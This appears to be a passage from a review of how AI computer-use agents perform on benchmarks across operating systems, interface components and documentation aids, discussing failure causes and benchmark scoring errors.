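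| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Tasks with purpose-built apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% | 2 |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% | 48 |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 43 |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 33 |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% | 27 |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% | 27 |

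All three models beat people on Linux. On macOS and iOS, even the best model is 25.6 and 33.5 points behind them.

The last column is evidence against the obvious explanation for the low scores, that the apps are unfamiliar. Every web task uses an app that Shen and colleagues wrote for the benchmark, yet Astra completed 87.5% of them, more than people did. iOS has fewer tasks in such apps than Android, but its scores are far lower.

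The totals allow a direct comparison between the platforms, because all seven purpose-built apps on iOS also run on Android. Opus 5.5 completed 39 of the 48 Android tasks. Even if all nine of its failures were in those seven apps, it completed 27 of the 36 tasks that use them, or 75%. On iOS it completed 20 tasks in total, so it completed at most 20 of the 27 that use these apps, or 74%. The actual difference is probably much larger, since these figures assume the smallest gap the totals permit. Something about iOS, or the particular tasks there, made the same apps harder to use.

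These results don't show that app knowledge no longer matters, because OpenShop follows the conventions of other shopping apps. It has a cart and a checkout, and a model that has learned how such apps work can guess where most things are. An app that puts features in less predictable places, such as PDF export under Print, would be a stricter test.

Familiarity with the platform is a more plausible explanation. OSWorld runs on Linux and AndroidWorld on Android, and developers can run many copies of these systems for their agents to practise on. The macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware, which makes practice on that scale harder. A model could therefore know what a calendar app does but have had little practice with the spinning wheels iPhones use for choosing dates.

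The models also entered their actions differently on iOS. On Linux, Windows and macOS, they wrote short Python commands to move the mouse and press keys. On iOS, they had to describe each tap in a structured format, usually giving its position as a fraction of the screen. That might explain some of the gap on iOS, but not the one on macOS, where the format was the same as on Linux.

The macOS tasks also took people more steps, an average of 89 compared with 46 on Android, although people finished them in less time. Extra clicks are little trouble for a person, but each one gives an agent another chance to lose track. In OpenBank, for instance, an agent found the right function but submitted the same transfer twice. Another agent, in the travel app OpenTrip, also found the right function and made five bookings, but it duplicated one and left out one that the user wanted.

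### The same button in a different format

On shorter tasks, the input format can make a large difference. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 kinds of interface component, such as date pickers, sliders and editable tables. Most of its 2,910 tasks take a person only a few steps. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks when it received the accessibility text along with a screenshot and could refer to controls by number. The same model, with the same knowledge of the components, completed 48.9% when it received only the screenshot and had to work out coordinates itself.

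Stronger models may depend less on the format. GPT-5.4 completed 81.5% of tasks with the text and 83.8% without it. Still, no model reliably handled some controls that people operate in one or two movements. With sliders, the agent usually found the right one but couldn't drag it to the right value.

Guan and colleagues also tried to count the causes of failure in two ways. A program classified 8,864 failed runs from five models, and a language model classified 2,752 failed runs from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Some of the results differ widely.

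| Cause | Classified by the program | Classified by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the procedure for the component | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| Choosing the wrong target | 11.2% | 31.6% |
| Not confirming the change | 11.6% | 20.0% |
| Setting a slider or similar control inaccurately | 20.2% | no such category |

In a typical procedural failure, the agent finds the right row of a table but never puts the table into editing mode. The agent doesn't know how that type of control works, which is a broader gap than not knowing one app.

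The percentages come from different sets of models, so they should differ somewhat, but the categories also affect them. The program starts with an assumption about what usually goes wrong with each component, then adjusts it using the recorded actions. It is therefore likely to count a failure with a slider as inaccurate dragging, whereas the language model had to put it in another category. Depending on the analysis, missing knowledge accounts for either a tenth or a quarter of failures.

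### Failures that were not failures

Explaining why an agent failed requires first confirming that it did. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models judged every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

They concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had completed the task but the scoring program rejected its answer, and in 7 the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. For OSWorld, 10 of 57 verdicts were wrong.

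Benchmark errors probably account for a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. If a benchmark wrongly fails 3% of all tasks, whatever the agent does, those tasks make up 6% of the failures of an agent that fails half the tasks, but 21% of the failures of one that fails only 14%. Some of Claude Fable 5's remaining failures on OSWorld-Verified may therefore be due to errors in the benchmark.

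That left 122 genuine failures, which Dong and colleagues classified by the earliest decisive error. Only 5 came from plans built around a feature that doesn't exist. In 36, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

The count of 5 is a direct estimate of how often hallucinated features cause an agent's run to fail, and the rate is low, at about 4%. But the classification has no category for an agent that doesn't know where a real function is. Such an agent might well repeat a useless click or loop without finding a new plan, and these behaviors accounted for another 20 failures.

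The judgements about causes are also shaky. The two language models' agreement on the causes of genuine failures was only 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed fairly well on whether a verdict was right, with a score of 0.71.

### Supplying the facts to stronger models

Supplying knowledge and measuring the gain is a more reliable way to find out whether missing knowledge limits an agent. Yoon and colleagues found that manuals and the training based on them raised two small agents' success on Slack by about 19 and 23 points, but small agents have the most to learn.

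Nguyen and colleagues found that tutorials added 11.1 points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.5 for the strongest. That trend suggests a leading model would gain almost nothing, though their results for agents that proposed three actions at each step, with a judge to pick one, make this less certain.

| Model | Three proposals, no tutorial | Three proposals, with tutorial | Share of failures removed |
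|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.5% | 46.8% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.4% | 57.4% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1% | 71.0% | 17% |

Here the tutorials removed nearly the same share of failures for every model. Even the strongest model evidently had gaps that a tutorial could fill, at least when it could consider several actions before choosing one. These tests used the familiar programs in OSWorld. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, Qwen3.8-27B can complete as few as about 30% of the tasks, which leaves much more room for written help.

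Tests with stronger models have mixed results, and the agents in them don't use the apps' graphical interfaces. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave four models the official documentation for eight desktop apps, which the agents operated through programming interfaces. The documentation did not consistently improve performance, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.9 points lower with it.

The organisation of the documentation may be part of the reason. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with and without the official documentation for two business systems. Each page of ERPNext's documentation describes one kind of record and how to create it. These pages helped the agent, partly by giving names it could not have discovered by exploring. With ServiceNow's documentation, however, the agent spent much of its budget looking things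 up and adopted needlessly complicated methods.

Expert-written skill files did help GPT-5.5 in the SkillsBench experiment, though on command-line tasks.

Wu and colleagues also found that changes to the apps themselves had a large effect. They gave the same tasks to the same agents on four releases of six programs. Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in every program. In the mapping program QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33% to 65%. Newer versions of QGIS give the agent more knowledge of the app as it works, through fuller descriptions of their functions. They also offer ready-made operations that replace long chains of commands, so the gain can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

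None of these experiments gave a leading model of autumn 2026 the facts about an unfamiliar app and then had it operate the app through the screen. The apps in OS-Omni would suit such a test because their makers know where every function is. The makers could move a few functions to unexpected menus and give half the agents a list of the new locations.
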